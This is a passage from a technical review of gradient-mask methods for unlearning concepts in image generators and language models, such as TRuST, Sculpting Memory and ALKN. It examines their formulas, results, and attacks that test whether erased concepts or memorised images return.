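One advantage of generating new pictures each time is that it might help TRuST catch backups. Once the model has partly forgotten dogs, its pictures for "dog" show something else, and the gradient measures which weights would now change the match with the prompt. Some of these weights may be able to bring the dog back. This would fit with Gong and colleagues' finding that gradients ranked backup heads better once the primary heads were gone.

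The formula in the paper sets a separate threshold for each type of matrix, but the pseudocode calculates a single threshold for all three, so it is unclear which one the rule uses. If value matrices tend to have larger gradients than key matrices, a single threshold would select mostly value weights.

### Penalising the number of selected weights

TRuST has two alternative training objectives. The Concept Influence Penalty (CIP) adds up the ones in the mask:

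CIP loss = β × (number of selected units) + preservation loss

The constant β is 0.001, so ten selected units give a penalty of 0.01. The idea is that a concept that depends strongly on fewer units is less strongly embedded in the model.

This formula has a serious problem because training needs a nonzero gradient, and the gradient of a count is almost always zero. In the example with ten weights, a tiny change to any of them might move the largest gradient from 1.1 to 1.0999. The mask would still contain a single 1 and the penalty would still be 0.001, so the penalty's slope is zero. The penalty changes only when a unit crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. If the formula is used as written, CIP contributes nothing to the update, and the model trains on the preservation loss alone.

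Mansi and colleagues also ran CIP without the preservation loss. When they had the model forget "dog", its pictures of cats got worse too. With a slope of zero and no other loss, the model would not have changed at all, so the code must do something else.

A common fix is to replace the hard cut-off with a smooth curve, so that a unit just above the threshold counts as slightly more than a half and one far above it counts as almost 1. This gives a usable slope, but computing it means differentiating a gradient, which takes a lot of memory. CIP's peak memory use was only 13.6 GB, against 50 GB for the other objective, which does differentiate a gradient. CIP therefore seems more likely to use a shortcut that needs less memory, though neither the formulas nor the pseudocode specifies one. The choice of shortcut determines the direction in which the selected weights move. The code, which Mansi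 and colleagues plan to put on GitHub when the paper comes out, should show which one they used.

Even with a good fix, the count is an odd thing to minimise because the threshold is relative. If three of the ten weights had gradients of 1.1, the threshold would rise to 1.32, the mask would be empty, and the penalty would fall from 0.001 to zero because more weights had become influential. A real network has far more weights and a messier spread of gradients, so this extreme case is unlikely. Still, a falling count is weak evidence of forgetting, and the pictures are much better evidence.

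### Reducing the model's sensitivity

The other objective, Concept Sensitivity Reduction (CSR), makes the model's noise prediction respond less to the weights:

CSR loss = β × log|∂ε/∂θ| + preservation loss

Here ε is the noise the model predicts for the target prompt and θ is the model's weights, so ∂ε/∂θ measures how much the prediction changes when a weight changes. Mansi and colleagues take the logarithm because the raw values are tiny, around 10⁻¹¹, and would have no noticeable effect on training. It also makes only proportional changes count, so halving a tiny sensitivity lowers the loss as much as halving a large one.

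Minimising this loss requires its gradient, which involves a second derivative. For a single weight:

slope of log|∂ε/∂θ| = (∂²ε/∂θ²) / (∂ε/∂θ)

Suppose the predicted noise is θ² and the weight θ starts at 0.5. The sensitivity is 2θ = 1, and the slope of its logarithm is 1/θ = 2. Ignoring β, a step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight to 0.4, where the sensitivity is 0.8. Repeated steps move the weight towards zero, where the curve is flat. The paper describes TRuST as using "Hessian-based" regularisation because the slope of the sensitivity's logarithm depends on the second derivative of the noise, and the Hessian is the table of all second derivatives.

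A weight can still contribute when the response is flat. A saturated unit has a flat response, so CSR could in principle leave a unit fully on and only make it insensitive to small changes. The pictures change after training, so this can't be the main effect, but a low CSR loss alone would not show that the concept is gone.

The natural logarithm of 10⁻¹¹ is about −25, which would make the first term of the loss roughly −0.025, but the sample value in the paper is positive, at 0.0126. Either the code reverses the sign somewhere, or it takes the logarithm of a quantity larger than 1.

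Unlike SalUn and UCE, TRuST does not require a replacement for the unwanted concept, but its loss therefore does not specify what the model should draw instead.

Mansi and colleagues call CIP "hard" unlearning and CSR "soft". They recommend CIP for resisting adversarial prompts and CSR for combinations of concepts, where CIP can leave the picture meaningless. Which objective is gentler probably depends on the concept, because in their nudity results CSR removed more of what the prompt asked for than CIP did. They measured this with TIFA, which turns a prompt into questions about the picture and reports the share that a vision model answers as expected. For prompts containing the removed concept, the average was 0.31 with CSR and 0.46 with CIP, and they describe CSR as "draconian" in this case.

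### Protecting everything else

Both objectives include the same preservation loss:

preservation loss = average of ‖ε(zₜ | c_p) − actual noise‖²

In this formula, zₜ is a noisy picture and c_p is the caption of something the model should still be able to draw. The formula is the ordinary training loss for a diffusion model, applied to 350 captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection. The photographs cover 80 everyday concepts.

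The loss is important for protecting related concepts. In the test without it, forgetting "dog" damaged "cat" but left "mountains" and "rocks" looking normal. This is consistent with a score that doesn't measure what else a weight does, since "dog" and "cat" probably share many weights.

The loss might protect only the concepts on its list. To test this, Mansi and colleagues split the 80 concepts in half and used only one half for preservation. After 50 steps of CIP, the average CLIP score had fallen from 0.3101 to 0.3053 on the protected half and from 0.3091 to 0.3068 on the other. Both drops are small, and the unprotected half lost less. But all 80 concepts come from COCO, a single collection of photographs, so the test provides little evidence about concepts similar to the target or subjects that COCO rarely covers.

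Mansi and colleagues also checked how much else disappears from a picture when the prompt includes the target. They removed Van Gogh's style, then used 300 prompts to request various objects in that style. After only ten steps, the style score fell from 0.883 to 0.183, while the object score fell from 0.933 to 0.817. The objects affected were mainly flowers, trees and other natural subjects. They suggest that the model associates these with Van Gogh because he painted them so often.

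The mask also limits what the preservation loss can repair. TRuST applies the mask to the gradient of the whole loss, so the preservation term can change only the currently selected weights. If an early step damages a weight that then leaves the mask, later steps can't restore that weight unless the mask selects it again, and can only compensate by changing other weights.

### How many units to select

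Mansi and colleagues compared three values of ξ with CIP. The accuracy column averages how often the model avoids the target and how often it still draws other concepts correctly:

| ξ | Units selected | Steps needed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 70 | 93.37% |
| 2 | 15 | 110 | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 300 | 100% |

With a larger mask, the model forgets faster but makes more mistakes, and the average doesn't show whether it failed to forget the target or damaged something else. Raising ξ from 2 to 3 almost triples the number of steps with no gain in accuracy, so 2 is a reasonable choice. Multiplying units by steps gives fairly similar products (2,380, 1,650 and 2,100), which suggests that forgetting takes a certain total amount of change, whether in many units at once or in a few for longer. Three settings are too few to establish this.

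The counts are puzzling. Mansi and colleagues define a concept neuron as a single weight in a query, key or value matrix, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 32 million such weights in its cross-attention layers. If the gradients followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 4.5% of them, or more than a million, would pass the threshold with ξ at 2. Real gradients don't follow a bell curve exactly, but it's hard to see how the rule could select only 15 neurons.

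It's also hard to see how 15 weights could be enough. The learning rate is 0.0001, and many optimisers move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Even if every step selected 15 new weights, 110 steps would slightly change at most 1,650 of the 32 million.

The numbers make more sense if a unit is an attention head's share of a matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers with eight heads each, so there are 384 shares across the three types of matrix. Selecting 15 of them is about 4%, roughly what a threshold of two standard deviations would normally produce. One of the paper's figures also shows gradients averaged over each head. To test whether switching the units off would be enough, Mansi and colleagues set the units' activations to zero, which makes sense for a head but not for a single weight.

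If that reading is right, TRuST is less fine-grained than its definition suggests. Fifteen shares contain between about 200,000 and 3 million weights, depending on the layers, and the selection can change at every step. That is still a small part of the network, but much larger than the handful of neurons that NeMo switches off. The worked example still applies under this reading if its ten gradients are treated as averages for heads instead of gradients for individual weights.

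### Removing combinations of concepts

Some unwanted pictures combine harmless things. A model should be able to draw a child or a glass of beer, but perhaps not a child drinking beer. An earlier method, CoGFD, has a language model work out how the concepts relate and then fine-tunes the whole image generator. TRuST treats the combination like any other target, so the user supplies the prompt "child drinking alcohol" and TRuST derives the mask from it.

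For this to work, the combination has to depend partly on units that its components don't use. Mansi and colleagues compared "cat" with "cat on a table" and found 7 shared units, 17 used for only the first, and 20 used for only the second. The edit can change those 20 without affecting cats, though some of them may also be used for "table". But the mask won't avoid the 7 shared units. A picture of a cat on a table scores worse if the cat disappears, so units used to draw cats also have large gradients for the combined prompt.

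In the largest test, CSR removed up to four combinations: a boy holding a gun, a drunk person driving a car, a child drinking alcohol, and a pregnant woman drinking alcohol.

| Combinations removed | Change in FID | TIFA, other prompts | CLIP score, other prompts | CLIP score, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.813 | 31.32 | 31.32 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.811 | 30.43 | 19.34 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.833 | 30.04 | 20.67 |
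| 3 | 0.26 | 0.780 | 30.77 | 21.15 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.788 | 30.72 | 21.09 |

Results for other prompts get only slightly worse. FID rises faster with each combination, but 0.75 is still small. Mansi and colleagues also found that the scores for the individual concepts held up during fine-tuning while the score for the combination fell, which took about half the steps that CoGFD needed.

The scores for the removed combinations may be lower than they should be. After an ideal edit, the model would still draw the child but change the drink, and the picture would match much of the prompt. A score of about 20 suggests a picture that matches hardly any of it, since UCE scored about the same on ordinary captions once its image quality had collapsed. Mansi and colleagues acknowledge that CSR sometimes suppresses one of the combined concepts. This may be acceptable when a user requests a picture of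 a child drinking alcohol, but the edit is then closer to refusing the whole prompt than to breaking the link between two concepts.

Mansi and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the model had to forget one arrangement of two things and keep another. After unlearning "cat on the table", the model could still draw a cat under the table, particularly with CIP. TIFA scores fell for the removed arrangement and stayed close to the original model's for the alternatives in most comparisons. They found no earlier method to compare with, and they present only a few examples. The mask can separate the two arrangements only as well as the CLIP score can, so the method may work poorly for relationships that barely affect the CLIP score.

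### Removing up to ten concepts

Removing many separate concepts is a different challenge because each one adds more edits to the same matrices. Mansi and colleagues increased the number of concepts to ten: sexual content, hate, violence, harassment, shocking content, self-harm, blood, guns, alcohol and knives. They used a vision-language model to check whether each concept appeared in the pictures.

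Average accuracy stayed near 100% for smaller numbers of concepts. With all ten, the edited model avoided the target in 90.6% of cases and still drew other concepts correctly in 97.2%. Forgetting therefore degraded more than drawing did, which is reasonable if image quality comes first but less reassuring for safety, since almost one attempt in ten still produced forbidden content. The 90.6% figure also includes errors by the vision model that judged the images, which can spot a knife fairly reliably but has a harder time with "hate" and "harassment" because they often depend on context.

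### Other image generators

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Mansi and colleagues also removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from SDXL-Turbo, a larger model built to generate images in very few denoising steps. They measured attack success rates with three sets of prompts. I2P is a standard list of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Ring-A-Bell constructs adversarial prompts without access to the edited model, and P4D optimises prompts with full access to it.

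| Model and objective | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1, CIP | 0.14% | 1.2% | 0.45% | 4.79 |
| SD 2.1, CSR | 0.73% | 2.2% | 0.74% | 3.24 |
| SDXL-Turbo, CIP | 3.12% | 1.53% | 0.57% | 3.10 |
| SDXL-Turbo, CSR | 3.51% | 1.87% | 0.86% | 1.11 |

The attack rates are low, and CIP resists every attack better than CSR on both models. But the comparison doesn't include the unedited models, so we can't tell how much TRuST contributed. The SDXL-Turbo results are also strange. The standard list succeeds about five times as often as prompts optimised to break the edited model, possibly because the P4D attack didn't work properly on this model.

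Mansi and colleagues conclude that TRuST transfers easily, with minimal collateral damage. The FID results don't really support the claim of minimal damage. Their headline FID change for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 0.02, and the smallest change on the other models is more than 50 times that. The method runs on other models, but it may preserve image quality almost perfectly only on the model they developed it on.

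CSR also needs a lot of memory on larger models. On SDXL-Turbo, it used 75.5 GB of an 80 GB graphics card's memory with only two pictures per batch, whereas CIP used 39 GB. A much bigger generator would require several cards or a way of estimating the second derivatives that uses less memory.

TRuST might also need a different search space on newer designs. It selects weights from the cross-attention layers, which are separate in all three models tested. Some later generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3, process text and image together in shared attention layers, so the weights that connect a prompt to a picture are also used for much of the rest of image generation.

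## Masks that change gradually during training

TRuST rebuilds its mask at every step from about five pictures, so one unrepresentative batch can cause it to update the wrong weights. A fixed mask avoids this problem after the first step but never adapts. Several methods combine evidence from many steps so that the selection can change without being decided by a single noisy batch.

The simplest way to combine evidence from different batches is to add up their gradients. Suppose a weight's gradient averages 1 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 3. The gradient from a single batch has the wrong sign about 37% of the time. Over 100 batches, the total averages 100 with a standard deviation of only 30, so the wrong sign becomes very unlikely.

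The drawback of summing gradients is that the totals respond slowly when different weights become important. If a weight has a gradient of 1 for 100 steps and zero afterwards, its total stays at 100. If another weight's gradient rises from zero to 0.5 after step 100, its total takes another 200 steps to reach 100, even though it is now the only one of the two that matters.

### Swapping a few weights at a time

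*Sculpting Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses running totals to remove several concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training uses two images at a time, so the gradients are very noisy.

Li and colleagues took the idea from dynamic sparse training, which trains networks with most of their connections missing. It regularly deletes some connections and adds the same number elsewhere, so the network can improve its structure as it learns. Li and colleagues do this to the mask instead of the network. A weight that leaves the mask keeps its current value and stops training.

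Their procedure has five stages:

1. Choose what share of the weights may change at any one time. Half of the cross-attention weights worked best.
2. Add up each weight's gradients over a warm-up period, and build the first mask from the weights with the largest totals.
3. Train with that mask for 100 steps while the totals continue to grow.
4. Remove some weights from the mask and replace them with the same number from outside it, again choosing those with the largest totals.
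5. Go back to stage 3, but swap a smaller share next time.

The paper specifies which weights enter the mask but not which ones leave. Dropping those with the smallest totals would be the obvious choice.

A cosine curve sets the share of the mask to swap at step t of T:

swap share = (r / 2) × (1 + cos(πt / T))

Here r is the share at the start. For illustration, take r = 0.3 and a mask of 1,000 weights:

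| Point in training | Swap share | Weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 300 |
| One quarter | 0.256 | 256 |
| Halfway | 0.150 | 150 |
| Three quarters | 0.044 | 44 |
| End | 0 | 0 |

The decline makes sense because a weight that enters the mask near the end has little time to train. But even this schedule can change much of the network. Nine evenly spaced swaps would bring in 1,350 weights, and only 1,000 start outside a mask that covers half of the total. Unless the same weights keep returning, most of those 1,000 will change at some point, so they lose the protection that a fixed mask would give them.

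The training loss also differs from SalUn's. SalUn might turn "church" into "golf ball", but Li and colleagues push each concept towards a broader category, so "tench" becomes "fish" and "church" becomes "building". When they remove concepts one after another, they add a term to keep the model's predictions for these categories close to those of the version saved after the previous removal. The term is meant to stop forgotten concepts from coming back.

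Their main test removes all ten classes of Imagenette, a small collection of photographs of easily recognised objects. A classifier then checks how often it still recognises the forgotten object:

| Method | Target accuracy | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Sculpting Memory | 0.084 | 26.43 |
| SalUn | 0.226 | 25.37 |
| ESD-x | 0.297 | 25.04 |
| MACE | 0.732 | 29.62 |
| ESD-u | 0 | 22.52 |

ESD-u forgets everything, but Li and colleagues report that its pictures are meaningless noise. MACE has the highest CLIP score in this table and forgets the least. The prompts seem to name the objects the models were meant to forget. If they do, part of MACE's high score comes from still drawing those objects.

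The averages hide large differences between classes. The classifier still recognises 41% of Sculpting Memory's garbage trucks. SalUn's average depends heavily on tench, which the classifier recognises 92% of the time. Without that class, the average would be 0.149.

When Li and colleagues ran their method with a fixed mask, target accuracy rose from 0.084 to 0.175 with ten classes removed, and from 0.093 to 0.194 with three. This is a fairly direct test of re-selection, since the loss stays the same. In the ten-class test, the fixed-mask version already beats SalUn by 0.051, presumably because its loss differs from SalUn's, and letting the mask change adds another 0.091 to that advantage.

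They then varied the interval between swaps:

| Steps between swaps | Target accuracy, ten classes |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 0.084 |
| 200 | 0.095 |
| 400 | 0.125 |
| Fixed mask | 0.175 |

Swapping every 400 steps still provides more than half of the benefit, while swapping every 50 steps does worse than every 200. Li and colleagues suggest that very frequent changes interfere with the optimisation, which would count against re-selecting at every step. But if the swap share follows the same curve, halving the interval also doubles the number of weights swapped over the whole run, so the problem might be the total turnover rather than the frequency.

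The smaller differences may also be noise. The paper gives single figures with no measure of variation between runs, and the results for individual classes are erratic. The classifier recognises 5% of gas pumps after the model forgets ten classes, 40% after it forgets six, and 6% after it forgets three, so the gap between 0.084 and 0.095 is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between 0.084 and 0.175 is more convincing, particularly because the three-class test has a similar gap.

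The method also removed most nudity. NudeNet detected 47 exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts, compared with 743 for the unedited model and 111 for MACE. FID barely changed, from 14.04 to 14.11.

### Learning a mask over successive requests

Requests to delete data rarely arrive all at once. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) study language models that must handle one request after another. In their main test, the model forgets five groups of four invented authors from TOFU.

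Two problems get worse with each request. The damage from each edit adds up. An edit can also partly erase material that a later request will cover, because the requests tend to concern similar things. If the later edit is as forceful as the first, it removes far more than it needs to.

Their method, ALKN, is based on task vectors. A task vector is the change in a model's weights after fine-tuning on some material. To remove the material, ALKN first trains the model to know it better, then moves the weights the opposite way:

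new weights = old weights − λ × (fine-tuned weights − old weights)

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and λ is 0.8, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.42.

Task-vector training is more stable than the obvious alternative, gradient ascent. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set directly, but that loss has no upper limit, so training can continue until the model is useless. Task-vector training lowers the loss by teaching the model the material better, so it has a natural end point, because the loss can't fall below zero. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove for a simple classifier that task-vector training converges and gradient ascent does not.

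ALKN masks the gradients during the fine-tuning stage, which determines the weights that the subtraction will change. Each weight has an underlying number m, and the mask includes the weights whose m is above a threshold. After each batch, ALKN adjusts m:

m ← m + λ × G_u × G_r − μ × M

G_u is the weight's gradient on the material to be forgotten, and G_r is its gradient on the retain set, which ALKN calculates once per request. M is 1 if an earlier request used the weight and 0 if not, so the last term favours weights that no earlier request has used. Because m builds up over time, one unusual batch has little effect. If the threshold is 3, a weight with m = 5 stays in the mask after a batch that lowers m by 1.

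The threshold rises during training, so the mask shrinks from all the weights to 30% of them. Weights with a low m therefore change a little before they freeze, while those with a high m train throughout. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prefer spreading the edit out this way to making drastic changes to a few weights, but it means ALKN's mask doesn't guarantee that any weight stays unchanged.

The update rule appears to have the wrong sign. It raises m when G_u and G_r agree, supposedly because those weights can change without harming the rest of the model. But if both gradients are 1 for some weight, fine-tuning lowers that weight to reduce the loss on the forget set. Subtracting the task vector then pushes the weight above its original value, which increases the loss on the retain set because G_r is also 1. The rule therefore favours weights where forgetting does harm. The derivation in the paper's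 appendix drops a minus sign just before this rule. Either the code uses the opposite sign, or the mask's benefit comes from something else, such as avoiding weights that earlier requests used.

ALKN also limits excessive forgetting by using a lower learning rate for parameters that earlier requests changed and by giving less weight in the loss to words the model has already partly forgotten. With the paper's settings, a word that the model predicts with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.27, while one predicted with a probability of 0.5 has a weight of only 0.007.

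The next table gives results for Phi-1.5, a small language model, after all five requests. The overlap column measures how closely the model's answers about the last group of authors match the correct ones, and a score of about 0.35 counts as forgotten. Utility combines several scores on material the model should still know.

| Method | Overlap with correct answers | Utility | Share of original utility |
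|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.985 | 0.524 | 100% |
| ALKN | 0.331 | 0.453 | 87% |
| ALKN without the mask | 0.307 | 0.389 | 74% |
| WAGLE | 0.373 | 0.301 | 58% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.323 | 0.184 | 35% |

NPO is a gentler form of gradient ascent, and WAGLE fine-tunes using a mask that it computes before training. ALKN preserves far more utility than either, though the 87% it preserves is less than the "over 95%" claimed in the paper's introduction. ALKN lost more utility when Llama-2-7B had to forget the text of three Harry Potter books. The model's score on a broad set of sentences from its likely training data fell from 0.764 to 0.562, or 73% of the original. With WAGLE, the score fell to 0.459.

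Removing ALKN's mask lowers utility on TOFU by 13 percentage points, although that version also forgets slightly more, which may explain some of the drop. This comparison only tests whether having a mask helps. Wuerkaixi and colleagues did not test whether changing the mask during training helps, which would require freezing ALKN's mask and keeping everything else the same. WAGLE uses a fixed mask, but it also trains differently, so its lower score doesn't answer this question.

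### Choosing weights where two gradients agree

ALKN is designed to combine the forget and retain gradients in a single score. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) develop this idea more carefully for image classifiers in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*.

They start with two losses that should both go down, one for forgetting and one for performance on the remaining data. If a weight's two gradients have the same sign, a small step in the right direction lowers both losses. If the signs differ, any step that helps with one makes the other worse. The simplest mask therefore includes a weight only when the signs agree:

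maskᵢ = 1 if (forget gradient)ᵢ × (retain gradient)ᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Disruption masking, a method for language models, uses the same test.

Unlike TRuST's relative threshold, this rule should shrink the mask as training approaches the best available compromise between the two losses. Dine and colleagues prove that no weight has two gradients with the same sign at that point, and they found that the mask did shrink as training approached it.

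The proof assumes exact gradients, but training only estimates them from small batches. When a gradient is close to zero, its sign on one batch is nearly random. Two such gradients will agree in sign about half the time by chance, and the mask will include the weight whenever they do.

To deal with this, Dine and colleagues estimate how likely it is that the true gradients agree. They divide each measured gradient by its typical noise and convert the result into a probability that the true gradient is positive, using the bell curve. If these probabilities are a for the forget gradient and b for the retain gradient, then:

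probability of agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If both gradients are positive and twice as large as their noise, a and b are both 0.977, and the probability of agreement is 0.955. If both are only a fifth as large as their noise, a and b are 0.579, and the probability is 0.513, barely above chance. The simple mask treats a weight the same in both cases. In one classifier, the signs probably agreed for about a quarter of the weights and probably disagreed for another quarter. For the remaining half, it was unclear whether they agreed.

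Dine and colleagues use the probability in two ways. One version includes a weight if its probability is above a set level. The other has no cut-off and multiplies each weight's update by the probability, which they call a focus vector. With very little noise, the focus vector does the same as the simple mask, and with a lot of noise, it halves every update.

They tested these masks with a method that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the rest. A classifier of house numbers had to forget a random tenth of its training pictures:

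| Mask | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on forgotten pictures, relative to retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | +3.1 points |
| Simple sign agreement | 76.0% | −46.1 points |
| Probability cut-off | 93.2% | +0.4 points |
| Focus vector | 93.4% | +0.1 points |

The simple mask badly damaged the classifier, but neither probabilistic version did. Dine and colleagues attribute the damage to the noise, which they say made the simple mask select weights whose true gradients disagreed.

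That can't be the whole explanation, because their cut-off is looser than the simple mask. A cut-off of 0.5 is equivalent to checking the signs, but they use 0.3, which admits many weights whose measured signs disagree, as long as the disagreement isn't too certain. The extra weights may help because the update gives the retain gradient 19 times as much influence as the forget gradient. When the two conflict, the update will usually follow the retain gradient and repair some of the damage, and the simple mask blocks these repairs.

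The noise estimate may explain why such a low cut-off works. It comes from Adam, a common optimiser that already stores a running average of each weight's squared gradient. But that average includes the gradient's typical size as well as its variation. For a perfectly steady gradient, the noise estimate therefore equals the gradient's size, which gives a probability of 0.84 where it should be 1. For two steady gradients with opposite signs, the formula gives a probability of agreement of 0.27, so a cut-off of 0.3 only narrowly excludes the weight.

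The results were more mixed when Dine and colleagues used random labels to make a classifier forget a tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The focus vector reduced the accuracy gap between the edited model and a retrained one on the forgotten pictures from 4.6 points to 0.4, while the gap with SalUn's mask was 4.7. But the edited model gave the same answer as the retrained one on only 90.6% of those pictures, down from 93.2% without a mask. It made about as many mistakes as the retrained model, but often on different pictures. A privacy attack identified 77% of the forgotten pictures as training data, compared with 84% for the retrained model and 89% without a mask, so the focus vector's result was slightly further from retraining than the unmasked method's.

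The focus vector adds about 22% to the running time. SalUn's mask added 55% in the same experiments because it needed an extra gradient. An overhead this large suggests that Dine and colleagues recomputed the mask throughout training, whereas the original SalUn computes it once.

### An early version from 2020

The idea of adjusting a mask during unlearning predates these methods. *Learn to Forget* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed Forsaken, which learns a "mask gradient" for a classifier. Despite its name, the mask gradient is a list of changes to the weights, which can take any value.

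At every step, Forsaken applies the current changes, checks the model's predictions on the forget set, and adjusts the changes to make those predictions more like the model's predictions on data it never saw in training. A penalty on the total size of the changes discourages unnecessary ones. The penalty for each weight is proportional to its average gradient size on a small sample of the data to be kept, less than 1% of the training set. If the average is 2.0 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the same change is penalized 20 times as heavily in the first weight.

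Forsaken therefore has no cut-off, much like the focus vector. Liu, Ma and colleagues report that it made a privacy attack reclassify more than 90% of the remembered examples as unfamiliar, on average over eight datasets, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

### How the schedules compare

"Dynamic" methods differ in much more than how often they update the mask. SalUn's fixed mask is included as a baseline:

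| Method | What it scores | When the selection changes | Weights that can change at one time | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Gradient of the forget loss | Never | Half | One gradient over the forget set |
| TRuST | Gradient of the CLIP score | Every step | Those more than two standard deviations above the mean | New pictures and another gradient at every step |
| Sculpting Memory | Running total of training gradients | Every 100 steps, in shrinking swaps | Half of cross-attention | One stored total per weight |
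| ALKN | Running total based on forget and retain gradients | Every step | All at first, 30% by the end | Two stored numbers per weight, plus a record of earlier masks |
| Focus vector | Probability that the two gradients agree | Every step | All, by different amounts | About 22% more time |
| Forsaken | The changes themselves | Every step | All, with a penalty | A slower optimiser and a sample of retained data |

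The running totals take little extra computation, because they reuse gradients that training needs anyway, but they do take memory. For a model with seven billion weights, storing one number per weight takes about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, and ALKN needs two. Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest storing only the sign of each large retain gradient and a zero for the rest, which would reduce the memory for retain gradients to under 2 GB. TRuST doesn't need this memory because it keeps no history.

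A mask can also change between requests and stay fixed within each one. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues) does this with NMKE, a method that corrects facts in language models instead of removing them. For each batch of corrections, NMKE scores the neurons again and uses the spread of the scores to decide how many to select. After 2,000 corrections, 94% had worked, compared with 32% for AlphaEdit, which changes whole layers. NMKE both changes fewer neurons and selects them again for each batch, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped.

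Most of the evidence for gradual masks has the same problem. ALKN and the focus vector each beat a method with a different mask or none, but neither paper compares its method with a version that keeps the same mask frozen. Li and colleagues made that comparison, and their result is the clearest evidence for letting the mask change.

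## Why switching off the identified neurons fails

If a small set of units held a concept, setting those units to zero would remove the concept in seconds, and fine-tuning would be unnecessary. Mansi and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

For "Van Gogh", the search identified 23 units. Setting all 23 activations to zero removed the painter's style but also spoiled unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. For "dog", the search identified 14 units, and the model still drew dogs with all 14 switched off.

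The evidence is a set of example images. Mansi and colleagues give no count of how often dogs still appeared and no comparison with 14 random units, so we can't tell whether dogs became rarer. They also didn't loosen the threshold and zero a longer list of units, which would have been an easy way to check whether 14 were too few.

The test may not have switched the units off completely. If each unit is one attention head's share of a matrix, as the unit counts suggest, the head still produces output when its key or query unit is zeroed. Its comparison scores all become zero, so softmax weights the value vectors equally, and every location in the picture receives their average, including the vector for "dog". Only zeroing the value unit stops the head from passing anything on.

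### Spread, sharing and take-over

Mansi and colleagues think that knowledge about dogs is spread across far more of the network than the 14 units, and that the Van Gogh units also hold information about other things. Other units may also take over once the selected ones are off, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. Each of these explanations calls for a different remedy.

One reason switching off the identified neurons can fail is that the knowledge is spread across more neurons than the search selected. If four neurons add 5, 4, 3 and 2 points to how dog-like the network rates a picture, switching off the top two leaves 5 of the 14 points, which may still be enough for it to recognize a dog. A wider fixed mask would solve this, because all four neurons affect the total from the start and a single search with a looser threshold would have found them.

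Fine-tuning only the top two neurons could even succeed, because it can push their contributions below zero, for example to −2 and −3, which cancels the 5 points from the others. A failed ablation therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning with the same fixed mask would fail.

Take-over is harder to deal with. Suppose the picture depends on whichever of two units is larger, so the output is max(5, 4) = 5. Changing the second unit slightly has no effect, so its gradient is zero, like an irrelevant unit's, and a gradient mask computed at the start leaves it out. Fine-tuning only the units in that mask gets stuck because the output can't drop below 4, however far the first unit falls. Once the first unit is below 4, the second has a gradient, and a new search will find it.

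Hand-overs in real networks are probably less abrupt. With a smooth version of the maximum, log(e⁵ + e⁴), the second unit starts with a gradient of 0.27, compared with 0.73 for the first, so a large enough mask could include it from the start. Re-selection is necessary only when the backup unit is almost dormant.

Neurons that serve several concepts are a separate problem, which neither a wider mask nor a repeated search solves. If a Van Gogh unit also helps draw faces, zeroing it damages the faces as well as the style. The remedy is to adjust the unit with a loss that also covers faces, or to choose units that matter less for other concepts. This is a good reason to prefer fine-tuning to ablation, but it applies equally to fine-tuning with a fixed mask.

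Mansi and colleagues conclude from the dog test that the search for neurons has to be repeated at every step. Their own explanations don't support this. If the knowledge is spread over more neurons than were switched off, a larger mask would address that, and if the neurons are shared with other concepts, a loss that protects those concepts would. Repeating the search would be necessary only if other neurons took over from the ones switched off, and Mansi and colleagues didn't test for this.

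### Memorised images that return after pruning

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NeMo really removes memorized images from Stable Diffusion. NeMo switches off a few neurons to stop the model from copying a training image, and it had looked like some of the best evidence that a short list of neurons is enough to remove what a model has memorized. Dominik Hintersdorf and Lukas Struppek, who led the NeMo paper, also worked on *Finding Dori*. The paper also tested Wanda, which deletes individual weights with large values and strong inputs.

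Their attack, DoRI, changes the text embedding directly instead of searching for a new prompt. It starts from the embedding of the original caption and takes 50 gradient steps to lower the pruned model's noise-prediction error on the memorised image. The team then generates ten pictures from the final embedding and counts the memorised image as recovered if at least one picture scores above 0.7 on a standard measure of copying.

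| Model | Copied from the original caption | Copied from the optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda | 0% | 73% |
| Unpruned, on images it never memorised | 0% | 0–2% |

For NeMo, a single step was enough to recover 73% of the images.

The last row of the table matters because an embedding can carry a lot of information. It contains 59,136 numbers, while the compressed picture contains only 16,384. With 1,000 steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues could make the unpruned model reproduce ordinary photographs it had never memorised. But those took about 500 steps, and pictures the model had generated itself took up to 200, whereas memorised images often needed ten or fewer. The speed of recovery therefore shows that the images are still in the weights. The limit of 50 steps is also important, because at 150 steps the attack "recovers" 25% of the images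 that were never memorised.

NeMo does stop most copying from the original captions, which is what Hintersdorf and colleagues designed it to do. An existing attack that can use only real text prompts recovered none of the images. Pruning may therefore be adequate for a hosted model that accepts only typed prompts, but not for one whose weights anyone can download. The results also fit the NeMo paper's suggestion that the neurons it identifies only trigger the copying.

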